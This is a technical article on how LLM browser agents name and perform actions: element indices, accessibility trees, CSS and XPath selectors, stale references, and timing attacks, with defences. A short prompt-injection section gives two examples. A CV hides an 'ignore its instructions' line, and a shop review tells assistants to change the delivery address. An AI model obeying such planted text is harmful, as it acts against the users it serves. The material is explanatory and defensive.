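# Action spaces of LLM browser agents: how an agent names, performs and records what it does on a web page

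## What a browser agent can see and do

A browser agent is a language model that operates a web browser for a user. The user writes a request in ordinary language, such as "order the blue kettle and add a birthday message", and the agent opens pages, fills in forms and presses buttons until it finishes the task or cannot continue. It works on the same pages that people use, so website owners do not have to provide anything extra for it. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several forms of browser agent: desktop programs that launch their own browser, extensions that run inside a browser the user already has open, and panels that overlay the current page.

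A language model takes in text (and often images) and produces text, so other software, called the executor, has to turn its output into real browser actions, such as a mouse click. The action space is the full set of commands the model may issue, with the arguments each command accepts. Much of what an agent can achieve, and of the harm it can do, depends on this set, which varies between systems more than a newcomer would probably guess.

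### The loop, on a checkout form

Suppose a shop's checkout page contains this form, with the code cut down to the parts that matter:

```html
<form>
  <div> ... delivery address and card number ... </div>
  <div>
    <label>Gift message <textarea name="gift"></textarea></label>
  </div>
  <div>
    <button type="button">Save for later</button>
    <button type="submit" id="place-order">Place order</button>
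  </div>
</form>
```

The agent's software might pass the end of that form to the model as three lines:

```
[14] textbox "Gift message"
[15] button "Save for later"
[16] button "Place order"
```

The numbers are element indices, labels that the software gives to elements in one snapshot of the page. The agent then goes round a loop:

1. The executor takes a snapshot, a description of the page as text, image or both, and the software puts it into the model's prompt along with the user's request and some record of earlier steps.
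2. The model emits one command, such as `fill("14", "Happy birthday, Mum")`.
3. The executor finds the element that 14 stands for and enters the text.
4. The executor takes a new snapshot, in which the box now holds the message, and the model emits its next command, `click("16")`.

The snapshot after that click shows an order confirmation, or maybe a complaint about the card number, and the loop carries on from there.

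*The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) presents BrowserGym, an environment that implements almost exactly this loop and puts several web-agent benchmarks behind one interface. According to its documentation, its central function takes one action as a string and returns the next observation. Formally, the set-up is a partially observable Markov decision process, which here means that each action changes the state of the world and the model sees only part of that state. For example, the model can't see the shop's stock database because it isn't on the page. The loop ends when the agent finishes, gives up or uses up its allowance of steps, which is mostly between 10 and 50 for BrowserGym's benchmarks.

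Commands fail fairly often, and the agent receives the error message with its next snapshot of the page. In one case from Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues, an agent tried to click the "Google Search" button while the auto-complete menu covered it, and Playwright, the browser-automation library underneath BrowserGym, raised an error. A command that the software cannot parse goes back to the model before the next snapshot. The researchers' standard agent gives the model four attempts to produce a readable command, then counts the task as a failure.

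Systems differ in how many commands an agent can issue per turn. *LoWAgent* (2026), a benchmark for web agents in low-resource languages, allows one action per step. The agent in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) may issue several commands in a single response, which its software runs in order. This saves time because each call to the model is slow, but the model has to choose the second command before it sees the result of the first.

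A milder version of that problem affects every agent, because the page stays live while the model is computing. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Atomicity for Agents* that this computation can take seconds or longer, that scripts and advertisements keep changing the page meanwhile, and that browsers offer outside software no standard way to freeze it. The executor therefore always applies a command to a somewhat later version of the page than the one in the snapshot.

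### What a snapshot contains

Jiang and colleagues sort snapshots into structured text, screenshots and mixtures of the two. The structured text comes from one of two trees that the browser keeps in memory.

The first tree is the Document Object Model, or DOM. MDN's *Document Object Model (DOM)*, part of a standard reference for web developers, describes it as a tree that the browser builds from a page's HTML and uses to display the page. Each button, field, link and piece of text in the checkout form is a node, and the third `div` is the parent of the two buttons. Scripts can read and alter the tree, so a page can change without reloading.

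The browser also derives an accessibility tree from the DOM for screen readers and similar tools. According to MDN's *Accessibility tree*, an entry can have a name, a description, a role (what kind of thing the element is) and a state (such as whether a box is ticked). The Scottish Government's *Document Object Model and the Accessibility Tree* gives the example of a comment button with the role "button", the name "Post Comment" and the state "focusable". An entry like this with an index in front has roughly the same form as the line `[16] button "Place order"`. The format was designed for blind users, but it also suits language models quite well because it keeps the controls and their labels and drops most of the decoration.

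Size is another reason to prefer the accessibility tree to HTML. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues warn that a page's accessibility tree can exceed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) and its HTML can exceed a million. Agents therefore usually trim what they show the model, and the model cannot refer by number to any element they cut.

Neither tree fully shows how the page looks, so the agent needs a screenshot to see overlapping elements, colours and the contents of images. BrowserGym supplies both trees, a screenshot, the position of each element in pixels, the addresses and titles of all open tabs, and any error from the last command. The developer decides which of these the model receives. In other systems, the agent makes some of its observations by issuing commands. NorthCUA's agent, for example, has separate commands for reading the page structure and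 for taking a screenshot.

### Origins and prompt injection

Browsers maintain a strong barrier between websites with different origins. An origin is the combination of scheme, host and port in a web address. W3C's *Same Origin Policy* gives the example of a page at `http://example.com` that tries to access the DOM of a page at `https://example.com`. The browser refuses because the schemes and ports differ. The policy is meant to let people visit untrustworthy sites without those sites interfering with their sessions on honest ones. But it restricts the scripts inside pages, so an agent that reads one tab and types into another can still carry information between sites, as a person can by copying and pasting.

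Prompt injection is text in a page, or in other data, that a model wrongly follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application, and the model does so. David C argues that a language model can't keep instructions and data apart as a database engine can, because it only predicts the next token of one continuous text. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix this.

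A browser agent is vulnerable to prompt injection because every snapshot adds text written by strangers to the prompt. If the checkout page displays customer reviews, and one reviewer tells shopping assistants to change the delivery address first, the model receives that instruction along with the user's request.

### Which actions exist

The designer of an action space must decide which actions exist, how a command names its target, and which arguments accept open text. These choices are largely independent. For example, a designer can offer very few actions but let one accept any text, or offer dozens and restrict nearly every argument to a short list of options.

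BrowserGym is a convenient example because its developers publish the full list of actions. The table combines the appendix of Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues with BrowserGym's *Action space* documentation page, which also includes the Python option.

| Category | Commands | Target | Open text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element | `click`, `dblclick`, `hover`, `focus`, `press`, `fill`, `clear`, `select_option`, `drag_and_drop`, `upload_file` | Element index | The text in `fill`; the file name in `upload_file` |
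| Coordinate | `mouse_move`, `mouse_down`, `mouse_up`, `mouse_click`, `mouse_dblclick`, `mouse_drag_and_drop`, `mouse_upload_file` | Horizontal and vertical position | The file name in `mouse_upload_file` |
| Keyboard | `keyboard_down`, `keyboard_up`, `keyboard_press`, `keyboard_type`, `keyboard_insert_text` | None: the keys go to whatever has focus | The text in `keyboard_type` and `keyboard_insert_text` |
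| Tab | `new_tab`, `tab_close`, `tab_focus` | Tab number, for `tab_focus` | None |
| Navigation | `go_back`, `go_forward`, `goto` | None | The address in `goto` |
| Other | `scroll`, `noop` (wait), `send_msg_to_user`, `report_infeasible` | None | The message or the reason |
| Python | Any program | Whatever the program refers to | The whole program |

That makes 32 commands, not counting Python. The software describes them in the model's prompt, with one or two examples for each. The designer can leave some out, and the sample description in the paper includes only 20.

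The Python row differs in kind from the others because raw Python is BrowserGym's basic action space, and the 32 named commands are a layer on top of it. The software translates a command such as `click("16")` into a short piece of trusted Python and runs that. Without the layer, the model writes the Python itself, which the documentation labels "UNSAFE!".

The actions in the list overlap considerably. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues show five ways to write a click on a forum's "Upvote" button: `click("169")`, `press("169", "Enter")`, a mouse click at a given position, and two versions in raw code. Deleting `click` would therefore do very little to stop an agent from buying things, since it could still place the order by pressing Enter on element 16.

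The commands also describe gestures, not their consequences. None of the 32 means "pay". `click("15")` saves the kettle for later and `click("16")` spends the user's money, but in the action space they are the same action with a different number.

Other systems set different limits on what an agent can do. NorthCUA's web agent has 24 commands, none of which runs code, and its command for opening an address checks it against a policy first. *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark that tests web agents against an adaptive attacker, allows ten types of action and gives the agent no way to open or switch tabs or leave the site it is working on. By contrast, *RiskWebWorld* (2026), which tests agents on fraud and risk work in online commerce, includes commands for solving slider puzzles meant to keep bots out and for running custom JavaScript.

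A short list of actions can still include large steps. *LoWAgent*'s command for filling in a form also submits it. On the checkout page, that command would write the gift message and place the order in one step, so the agent could not check the page in between.

The mixture of pointing at elements and pointing at the screen goes back to MiniWoB++, a suite of small browser tasks released with *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (2018). *A data-driven approach for learning to control computers* (2022) notes that agents acting directly on DOM elements in MiniWoB++ could reach ones that were not visible. The suite's current documentation, Farama Foundation's *Action Space*, lists clicks on elements, clicks on points on the screen, key presses and typing. A designer can limit the length and characters of typed text, or have the agent pick a value from the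 task's own list of fields.

### How a command names its target

A click needs a target, and there are five common ways to name one. Here is the click on "Place order" in each of them, in a neutral notation:

| Way of naming | Command | How the software finds the button |
|---|---|---|
| Element index | `click(16)` | It looks up which element had the number 16 in the snapshot |
| CSS selector | `click("button#place-order")` | It searches the DOM for a button whose `id` is `place-order` |
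| XPath | `click("//form/div[3]/button[2]")` | It goes to the form, then to the third `div` in it, then to the second button in that |
| Screen point | `click(x=412, y=655)` | It sends a mouse click to that position, and the browser delivers the click to whatever lies on top there |
| Description | `click("the Place order button")` | A further step picks out the element that fits the words |

CSS selectors and XPath are small pattern languages for picking elements out of a page, and both existed long before browser agents. Descriptions are the least standardized of the five ways to name an element. *BAGEL* (2024) used them for its MiniWoB++ tasks, with commands such as "Click on the red button". A system that uses descriptions also needs a way to match each one to an element.

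All five commands press the same button on this page at this moment, but the model needs different things to write them. It needs a snapshot with numbered elements to write `16`, and it needs to judge a position, normally from a screenshot, to write the point. The selector and the XPath require some knowledge of the page's code. A model that receives only the three-line summary above lacks that knowledge, because `[16] button "Place order"` doesn't show that the button is in the third `div` or that its `id` is `place-order`.

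The point, the XPath and the selector also depend on different facts about the page. If the shop puts a new banner above the form, the "Place order" button moves down the screen and the point no longer falls on it, but the XPath still works. If the shop swaps the two buttons, the XPath now matches "Save for later", while the selector still matches "Place order".

### Which arguments are open text

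With three numbered elements on the page, `click` has only three possible arguments, so every click the model might request can be listed. `fill` also takes an element number, but its second argument can be any string, such as the user's home address or a paragraph copied from another tab, so there are too many possible calls to list. This second kind of argument is called a free-text argument. Going by the table, BrowserGym uses free-text arguments for typing, web addresses and messages to the user. File names are a borderline case because the file has to exist.

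Selectors, XPaths and descriptions are also strings that the model can write freely, but as click targets they can at most pick out something already on the page.

NorthCUA's "Ultrafast" version uses the difference between closed and open arguments to run faster. It keeps at most 150 elements from each snapshot and adds a small classifier that scores the available operations and elements and picks one directly. When the classifier is confident about a click, the agent doesn't need to generate text. The full model still handles typing into a field, because text such as a gift message can't be chosen from a finite list. On web tasks that both versions completed, Ultrafast took less than half the time on average.

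In a test on recorded steps, the hybrid, using a simpler variant of the classifier, matched the recorded action exactly in 46 more of 2,576 click steps than full generation did, but in 25 fewer of 906 typing steps. This suggests that the classifier can take over choosing from a list without loss, and that the difficulty is in typing. However, the differences are small and come from a single training run, and exact matching counts a harmless rewording as an error.

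## Numbered page elements

The 16 in `click("16")` refers to an element only because the agent's software has scanned the page, picked out the elements worth listing, numbered them and kept a map from each number to its element. Any of these steps can go wrong even when the model makes no mistake.

Two systems have fairly full documentation of the process: browser-use, a widely used open-source library for building browser agents, and Prune4Web, a research agent that Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe in *Prune4Web* (2025).

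### From page to number and back

Prune4Web first runs a script in the live page that applies two tests to every element in the DOM. The interactivity test checks the element's tag (such as `button` or `a`), its role, attributes such as `onclick`, any click listeners, and the style of the mouse cursor, since pages often show a hand over things people can click. The visibility test drops elements that are invisible or covered by something else. In the checkout form, the gift box and the two buttons should pass, while the `div`s around them fail because they only arrange the page.

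The software numbers the elements that pass and keeps a map, which for the checkout form might look like this:

```
14 -> //form/div[2]/label/textarea
15 -> //form/div[3]/button[1]
16 -> //form/div[3]/button[2]
```

The model receives the numbers and labels but not the paths. According to the tutorial *Chapter 4*, an earlier version of browser-use worked in much the same way, giving each visible, interactive element a `highlight_index` and storing the matching elements in a `selector_map`. More recent code, which Glama reproduces, builds a fuller record of each element from the DOM, the accessibility tree and a layout snapshot.

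Prune4Web then cuts the list to the 20 highest-scoring elements before the final choice. Given a sub-task such as "place the order", a model writes keywords with weights from 1 to 50, and a fixed Python function scores every element by how well its text and attributes match them. On 1,101 recorded steps, a small fine-tuned model acted correctly 88.28% of the time with this shortlist, compared with 46.80% with the full HTML.

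The shortlist contained the right element in 97.46% of those steps. When GPT-4o wrote the keywords without fine-tuning, the figure was 85.56%, so in about one step in seven the model had no right answer to choose. These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because Zhang and colleagues had already discarded steps where the keywords in their training data failed to bring the target into the top 20, and they drew the test steps from what remained.

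Once the model returns a number, the executor looks up the element's XPath and CSS selectors and tries a normal click. If that fails, it sends a JavaScript click event straight to the element. Zhang and colleagues added this fallback for sites built with complex front-end frameworks such as React or Vue.

Unlike a normal click, a scripted click goes to the chosen element even if something covers it. If a shop displays a notice about extra charges over its checkout form, a person has to deal with the notice first, but a scripted click could place the order while the notice is still showing.

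*WebFovea* (Han, 2026) provides some evidence that agents need a fallback like this. In a test on a frame (a page embedded inside another page) from a different origin, three physical clicks did nothing, while one scripted click worked. Han's agent doesn't use the fallback in frames from CAPTCHA providers, where scripted events had no effect in tests and are what anti-bot systems check for.

### What the list leaves out

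The model can only click by number on elements that the scan listed, and scans miss things for several reasons.

The most basic limitation of numbering elements from the DOM is that a control may not be in the DOM. A page can draw its controls on a canvas, a single DOM element whose contents are pixels. *The Impact of Element Ordering on LM Agent Performance* (Chi, Talwalkar and Donahue, 2024) gives the example of a Google Slides presentation whose title and subtitle boxes were missing from the DOM. A list built from that DOM has no number for either box, even if both are clearly visible in a screenshot.

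Some controls sit in a shadow DOM, a separate tree that a page component keeps for its own parts. A scan that numbers page elements has to be written to search these trees too. Browser Use's *Available Tools* lists clicking by index as the ordinary way to click. It also lists a command that runs JavaScript in the page, for cases such as shadow DOM and custom selectors.

Frames cause a similar problem. A shop may embed its card-number field from a payment company's site, and the same-origin policy stops a script in the shop's page from reading that frame. Browser-use's developers dealt with this in 2025 by dropping Playwright and controlling Chrome directly through its debugging interface. Sweeting writes in *Closer to the Metal* that their new element records include each element's frame and browser process target, so the software can send a click to the right place.

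Unusual markup is harder to handle with a general rule, because a developer can turn a plain `div` into a button with a few lines of script. *WebRISE* (2026), a benchmark for model-generated web pages, therefore uses broad criteria. Its list includes elements with event listeners, elements that change the cursor, and parts of the page that appear only on hover. It also marks elements that have appeared since the previous step. Broader criteria find more controls but make the list longer.

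Nobody seems to have a good figure for how often a scan leaves out the element an agent needs. Zhang and colleagues treated such cases as errors in the original dataset and removed them, so their results can't provide one.

Clicking a numbered element doesn't always work. Han's agent, which works from screenshots, clicked the same dropdown nine times and gave up, because the browser draws a standard dropdown's menu outside the page. Browser-use has separate commands for reading a dropdown's options and selecting one.

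Leaving "Place order" off the list wouldn't prevent the purchase, and neither would deleting `click`, because browser-use can also send key presses and run JavaScript. A developer who wants to prevent purchases needs a control somewhere else.

### The order of the list

The numbers usually follow the order in which the scan reaches elements in the DOM. Chi and colleagues found that this order matters a good deal. They gave GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5 Pro tasks from VisualWebArena, a benchmark of web tasks that involve images, with a screenshot containing numbered boxes and a text list of the page's elements, and then shuffled the elements.

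| Order of elements | GPT-4V success | Gemini 1.5 Pro success |
|---|---|---|
| DOM order | 74.07% | 64.03% |
| Random | 37.04% | 37.04% |
| By position, left to right and top to bottom | 53.70% | 38.88% |
| By position, keeping near neighbours together | 61.11% | 44.44% |

The paper's main result is a difference of up to 49% in relative performance. Shuffling the list lowered Gemini's performance about as much as deleting the text of every button, link and paragraph from it, which left Gemini with 35.18%. Chi and colleagues noticed that agents often used neighbouring entries as clues. This makes sense for a shopping basket, where a button labelled "Remove" is ambiguous until the model sees which product comes just before it.

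The size of the effect is less certain. The test used some 50 "easy" tasks that the original agent had completed with the list in DOM order, which favours that order. The paper also gives a second figure for GPT-4V with shuffled elements, 44.44%. The models date from 2024 and are much weaker than those available in late 2026, so the 49% shouldn't be applied to current agents. Still, a developer who changes the scan may change how well the model chooses, even if every element stays on the list.

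### From the model's choice to the click

Software can easily detect when an agent chooses an element number that isn't on the list. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) describes a smartphone agent that caused a program error by trying to tap element 70 when the software had detected only 66 elements. The study places this in a class of failures in which the agent works from evidence that is nonexistent, stale or not tied to the live target. This class made up 26.3% of the failures in the study.

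The usual remedy is to check the index before acting. *From Bug Reports to Browser-Executable Procedures* (2026) describes an agent that reproduces reported website faults and accepts only indices that appear in the current browser state. In Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, an automated test called *click tool browsertest* checks that a click on a nonexistent element ID returns an error and that the page receives no click.

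None of these checks helps if the model writes 16 when it should have written 15. Both numbers are on the list, so the executor places the order instead of saving the kettle for later.

The action the executor performs can also differ from the one the model intended. Shahnovsky and Dror (2026) measured this in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* by comparing, at each step, the action the model stated in its reasoning with the action that followed. They ran two GPT-4o-mini agents on the 812 tasks of the WebArena benchmark. The actions matched 82.45% of the time for the agent that decided one step at a time and 89.89% of the time for the agent that wrote a full plan first.

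Shahnovsky and Dror interpret this to mean that the agents typically chose the right element but sometimes failed to act on it. The measure doesn't quite show that, because it compares the model's stated intention with the result, not with a correct answer. If the model names the wrong button and the executor presses it, the step still counts as a match. The agents completed only 38.41% and 36.29% of their tasks respectively, so an agent can have a high match rate and still fail most of its tasks.

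Still, the mismatches were common, at roughly two or three per task in runs that averaged about 15 and 20 steps. Some came from formatting, as when a model wrote `scroll [direction=down]` but the software accepted only `scroll [down]`, so nothing happened. Other times, a valid action failed for no observable reason. Some of these actions worked after one or two retries, but others were repeated until the agent hit the limit and the task ended.

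Newer models probably make fewer formatting errors than GPT-4o-mini, but a better model doesn't fix an executor that misreports what happened. Han's software at first checked only the main page for changes, so it reported that a successful click inside a frame had no effect, and the model abandoned the action.

### Stale indices

Because the page stays live while the model is choosing, an index can be stale by the time the executor uses it. Suppose the shop adds a late "Add gift wrap" button after the snapshot. A fresh scan of the checkout form would give this list:

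```
[14] textbox "Gift message"
[15] button "Add gift wrap"
[16] button "Save for later"
[17] button "Place order"
```

The model is still using the old list, so it outputs `click("16")` to place the order. The result depends on how the executor handles a stale index.

An executor that renumbers the page and looks up 16 in the new list will press "Save for later", which is annoying but harmless. The result is worse if the gift-message box instead disappears while the model is generating a command to save the kettle for later, because "Place order" then becomes number 15 and `click("15")` spends the user's money. *WebRISE* renumbers after every browser action, which is safe as long as the model receives the new list before it issues another command. An agent that sends several commands in one response doesn't have that protection, since its first command may change the page before the others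 run.

Keeping the old map from numbers to elements doesn't entirely solve the problem if the map stores each element's position. Prune4Web's executor looks up an XPath or CSS selector and applies it to the current page. After the page adds the new button, the stored path `//form/div[3]/button[2]` leads to "Save for later" instead of the button the agent chose.

An executor can instead hold a reference to the original DOM node. Chrome assigns each node an internal number, the backend node ID, which browser-use now stores along with the element's position and some fallback selectors. The *Selectors* documentation for agent-browser, a command-line tool for agents, describes refs such as `@e2` that point to the exact element from the snapshot without searching the page again. With such a reference, the click reaches "Place order" despite the extra gift-wrap button. Docs.rs' *chrome-agent 0.15.0*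 notes that IDs of this type stay the same from one snapshot to the next but change after a navigation.

A site can also replace a button with an identical new one, which leaves the executor with a reference to a node that no longer exists. In agent-browser this caused an error until March 2026, when version 0.20.6 began searching the accessibility tree again for an element with the same role and name (NewReleases, *github vercel-labs/agent-browser v0.20.6*). This works for a single "Place order" button, but on a page with twenty "Add to basket" buttons the search could presumably find the wrong one.

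A reference that stays valid after its element changes is more dangerous, because it produces no error. A commit note by the developer leeguooooo (2026) describes a React page on which the model chose "Add post". Before the click, React reused the same DOM node for a button called "Post all". The reference was still valid, so the click published a whole thread. The fix checks the element's identity before using a stored reference.

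An executor can refuse outdated numbers. In *chromewright 0.3.0*, as documented on Docs.rs, a reference contains the document, the snapshot revision and the index. This lets the software distinguish element 16 in the old list from element 16 in the new one. But the revision number changes only when a new snapshot is taken. *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents across different devices, tested this in a small experiment with two attempts per condition. When the software had taken a newer snapshot, it rejected the old action both times. When the page had changed but there was no new snapshot, the outdated action went through both times. Two attempts are very few, but the result follows from how the check works.

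A browser tool can also err by rejecting valid element references. A user's bug report, *Browser_click always returns "Element reference is stale" in cursor-ide-browser*, describes a tool that rejected references as stale on every click, even on an unchanging page with one button. The tool accepted the same references for typing.

The table applies these designs to three changes on the checkout page.

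| What the executor does | New button appears before the target | Site replaces the target with an identical copy | Site reuses the target under a new label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks the number up in a fresh list | Presses the wrong button | Presses the right button | Presses the relabelled button |
| Holds the original node | Presses the right button | Fails, or searches by role and name | Presses the relabelled button |
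| Holds the node and checks its label first | Presses the right button | Fails, or searches by role and name | Refuses |
| Refuses numbers from superseded snapshots | Refuses only if there is a newer snapshot | Refuses only if there is a newer snapshot | Refuses only if there is a newer snapshot |

Checking the label seems the best of these options for a button that spends money. Some tools avoid ambiguous targets. *ProgramDistill* (2026) uses temporary numbers for live actions but acts on an element only if it can also build a selector that matches that element alone, partly because a bare number would be useless in a saved record.

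### Pages that change on purpose

Security researchers call this gap "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU. Jiang and colleagues define the failure in terms of what an action refers to. Let `s_c` be the state of the page at the snapshot, `s_u` its state when the action runs, and `Bind(a, s)` the element or value that action `a` refers to in state `s`. The agent has a problem when both of these hold:

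```
s_c ≠ s_u
Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)
```

The gift-wrap button satisfies the first condition under any executor. It satisfies the second only if the executor lets 16 drift to another element.

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on 14 cases: nine pages with scheduled changes and five real websites. Five cases changed the layout, for instance by placing a subscription pop-up over a link. Seven changed data such as prices, and two involved steps that expire, such as entering a one-time code. Browser-use, Agent-E and WebVoyager resisted all five layout changes but failed the other nine cases. The remaining seven agents failed all 14.

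The researchers attribute the difference mainly to how agents name their targets. If an agent names an element, the click still reaches that element when it has moved and usually fails when it has disappeared. An agent that names a screen position clicks whatever is now at that position.

Element indices don't help with the data changes. In one case, the user asks the agent to buy a ticket if it costs at most $600, and the price rises from $500 to $700 while the model is computing. The index still refers to the same button, with the same node and label, so even the careful executor in the table would press it and buy a ticket above the user's limit.

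A hostile site can time such changes deliberately. In Jiang and colleagues' threat model, the attacker controls only a site that the agent visits, and the page still works normally for people. The attack uses no prompt injection, so even a model that ignores all malicious instructions is exposed. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) examines a stronger attacker who can already run code on the user's computer. In its test, a click on a checkout page led to the attacker's destination, and comparing screenshots wouldn't have caught the change because the images before and after it were identical to the pixel.

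Jiang and colleagues' defence monitors the page while the model is computing, using built-in browser functions that report changes to the DOM and to the size of elements. Just before the action, the software checks these reports, and if it finds a relevant change it cancels the action and alerts the user. Jiang and colleagues added the defence to one of the agents that had failed every case and ran each case ten times, and the failure did not occur in any run. A warning in the prompt to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference.

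The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step. It cut the gap before the click from around 10 seconds of model computation to about 0.13 seconds between the final check and the click. An attacker would find the shorter gap much harder to hit, especially without knowing when the model will finish.

This result is strong, but the test was small and measured wrong actions avoided rather than tasks completed. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisements and other harmless widgets, which change constantly, can cause unnecessary pauses. Their monitors also cover only frames from the page's own origin, which would exclude a card form embedded from a payment company.

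Closing the remaining gap requires browser support. Jiang and colleagues propose that an agent submit each action with a condition, such as the identity of the target, and that the browser perform the action only if the condition still holds. Chrome's agent tools appear to do something similar. A comment in GitCode's *tool base*, a copy of Chromium source code, describes a check that the target has not changed between observation and use. This check runs before the tool receives the node and the point to click.

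## CSS selectors and XPath

CSS selectors and XPath expressions refer to elements through the page's own code, so an agent can save one and reuse it a month later, unlike an element index, which works only with the snapshot that assigned it. Software testers have used saved selectors for years, and much of what is known about how selectors fail comes from their experience.

### Reading the two notations

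The table shows how to pick out parts of the checkout form in each notation.

| To find | CSS selector | XPath |
|---|---|---|
| Every button | `button` | `//button` |
| The element with a given `id` | `#place-order` | `//*[@id="place-order"]` |
| The element with a given name | `[name="gift"]` | `//*[@name="gift"]` |
| Buttons anywhere inside the form | `form button` | `//form//button` |
| Buttons directly inside a `div` | `div > button` | `//div/button` |
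| The second button in its parent | `button:nth-of-type(2)` | `//button[2]` |
| The button with a given text | No standard equivalent | `//button[normalize-space()="Place order"]` |
| The `div` that holds "Place order" | `div:has(> #place-order)` | `//*[@id="place-order"]/..` |

In CSS, `#` marks an `id` and a dot marks a class, which is a label that developers attach to elements mainly for styling. A `>` means "directly inside" and a space means "anywhere inside". XPath looks more like a file path: `/` goes down one level, `//` goes down any number of levels and `..` goes back up one. Square brackets hold a condition, in which `@` marks an attribute and a bare number is a position, counting from 1.

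XPath can both match text and move up the tree, which is useful on pages with repeated elements. An example on Playwright's *Locators* page has two product cards, each with a heading and an "Add to cart" button. The XPath `//h3[.="Product 2"]/../button` finds the heading, then moves up to its card and down to that card's button. Standard CSS can't do this. Its newer `:has()` can select a card that contains a heading, but it can't check the heading's text.

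Some tools add their own text matching to CSS selectors. According to Playwright's *Other locators*, Playwright accepts `button:has-text("Place order")`. A browser's built-in selector engine would reject this because `:has-text()` is not standard CSS, so a selector that works in one tool may fail in another.

A standard CSS or XPath search from the top of the page doesn't enter a shadow DOM, which is a component's separate tree of elements. Playwright's CSS selectors can enter one if the component's developer left it open, but its XPath selectors can't, and neither can enter a closed one.

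### No match, one match, several matches

When an executor receives a selector, it searches the current page, and the search can return any number of elements.

If no element matches the selector, the executor typically waits briefly in case the page is still loading, then returns an error. *Understanding Common Errors*, a guide to the older automation tool Selenium, lists three likely causes. An earlier action may have failed and left the browser in the wrong place, the element may not have loaded yet, or the selector may be out of date.

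If several elements match, the result depends on the tool. Selenium returns the first match. In the example in its *Locator strategies* page, the first-name and last-name boxes share the class `information`, and a search for that class returns the first-name box. CodeceptJS also clicks the first match unless the tester turns on strict mode, according to its *Element Selection* page. Playwright raises an error by default. On the checkout form, `form button` matches both buttons, so Selenium would press "Save for later", while Playwright would raise an error without pressing either button.

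A strictness check only counts matches, so if a selector matches exactly one element, the executor acts on it even if it is the wrong one. On a page with one form, `//form/div[3]/button[2]` can never match more than one element, so any button in that position passes the check.

### Who writes the selector

The selector in an agent's command can come from the model, from the executor, or from a person or earlier run that saved it.

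A model that writes selectors during the task can reach elements that a numbering scan missed. But it needs the page's HTML, which can be enormous, and it can make mistakes that are impossible with a short list of numbers, such as leaving out a bracket or writing `button.checkout` because many shops have one. These faulty selectors usually match nothing, so the error shows up within seconds.

An executor can also derive the selector from an element that the model chose by number, as Prune4Web's does. The model then can't get the selector's syntax wrong, and the software can test the selector on the live page before using it. *ProgramDistill* builds its selectors from properties such as an element's role, label, visible text or link. It acts only when a selector matches exactly one element, which is safe but prevents the agent from pressing any of twenty identical "Add to basket" buttons.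 Software that records an element's full path can always produce a selector, but the next change to the page may break it.

Finally, a person or an earlier run can save a selector for replay. Replay saves time and money because no model has to find the element again. Each run also attempts the same steps. Packaged functions for agents may also contain saved selectors. However, the page may change in the weeks or months between saving and use, and perhaps no model looks at it before the click.

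### What happens when the page changes

Suppose an earlier run saved `//form/div[3]/button[2]` as the way to place an order. The shop then adds a coupon button, and the third `div` becomes:

```html
<div>
  <button type="button">Apply coupon</button>
  <button type="button">Save for later</button>
  <button type="submit" id="place-order">Place order</button>
</div>
```

As with the gift-wrap button, the saved path now leads to "Save for later". The click works, so the executor returns no error. Unless something checks for an order confirmation, the user believes the kettle has been ordered.

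Other selectors for the same button break when the page changes in other ways. The table shows the effect of each change separately, assuming the site's build software gave the "Place order" button the class `css-1a2b3c`.

| Selector | Shop adds "Apply coupon" first | Shop renames the button "Buy now" | New build changes the class names |
|---|---|---|---|
| `//form/div[3]/button[2]` | Presses "Save for later" | Presses the right button | Presses the right button |
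| `//button[normalize-space()="Place order"]` | Presses the right button | No match | Presses the right button |
| `button.css-1a2b3c` | Presses the right button | Presses the right button | No match |
| `#place-order` | Presses the right button | Presses the right button | Presses the right button |

A missing match stops the run, which is annoying, but it is much better than a silent click on the wrong button.

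*Beyond LLM-based test automation* (2026) notes that some front-end frameworks generate new class names with each build, which is why names like `css-1a2b3c` are common. A selector that relies on such a name can also match the wrong element without raising an error. If the shop styles "Apply coupon" exactly like "Place order", the two buttons may share a class, and a tool that takes the first match will press the coupon button.

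An `id` is reliable only if a developer chose it and keeps it. In an example from *ProgramDistill*, a text box labelled "Card title" has the `id` `:r3:` in one build and `:r7:` in the next. Its class also changes, and only the label stays the same.

The best selector for a tester may not be the best one for an agent. Playwright's documentation calls test IDs, which developers add to elements for testing, the most resilient option because they still match after an element's text or role changes. That is useful to a tester, but if a shop changed "Save for later" to "Buy now" and kept the test ID, an agent that relied on it would spend the user's money. Agent developers also can't normally ask shops they don't run to add test IDs.

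### Self-healing selectors

A self-healing selector is one that software replaces automatically when it stops working. Typically, the software searches the current page for the element that most resembles the old target, builds a new selector for it, retries the action and saves the new selector for later runs. Older systems judge resemblance from the page's structure or appearance, while newer ones often use a language model.

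Healing software that replaces a broken selector with one for the most similar element can choose the wrong element. Suppose a saved run clicks the button matched by `//button[normalize-space()="Save for later"]`, and the shop removes that feature. The selector now correctly matches nothing. The healing software looks for a similar button in the same `div`, finds "Place order" and clicks it. The page changes, so the repair seems to have worked. The software then saves the new selector, and the next run will also place an order.

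Developers can reduce this risk by checking repairs before using them. In *Social-Annotate* (2026), a browser extension for collecting social media data, a language model proposes new selectors and the software tests them against a saved page. If they fail, the model receives the error and tries again. The software also loads the proposed selectors in a real browser and gives operators a summary of what changed. Users can tell the system which features a platform lacks, such as reposting on WhatsApp, which should stop it from searching for a button that doesn't exist.

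*Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) describes a system that stores a small Python program for each of 320 questions. Each program extracts the current answer from a live website. About 5% of the programs needed repair during the evaluation because the sites had changed, and a repair agent got all of them running again.

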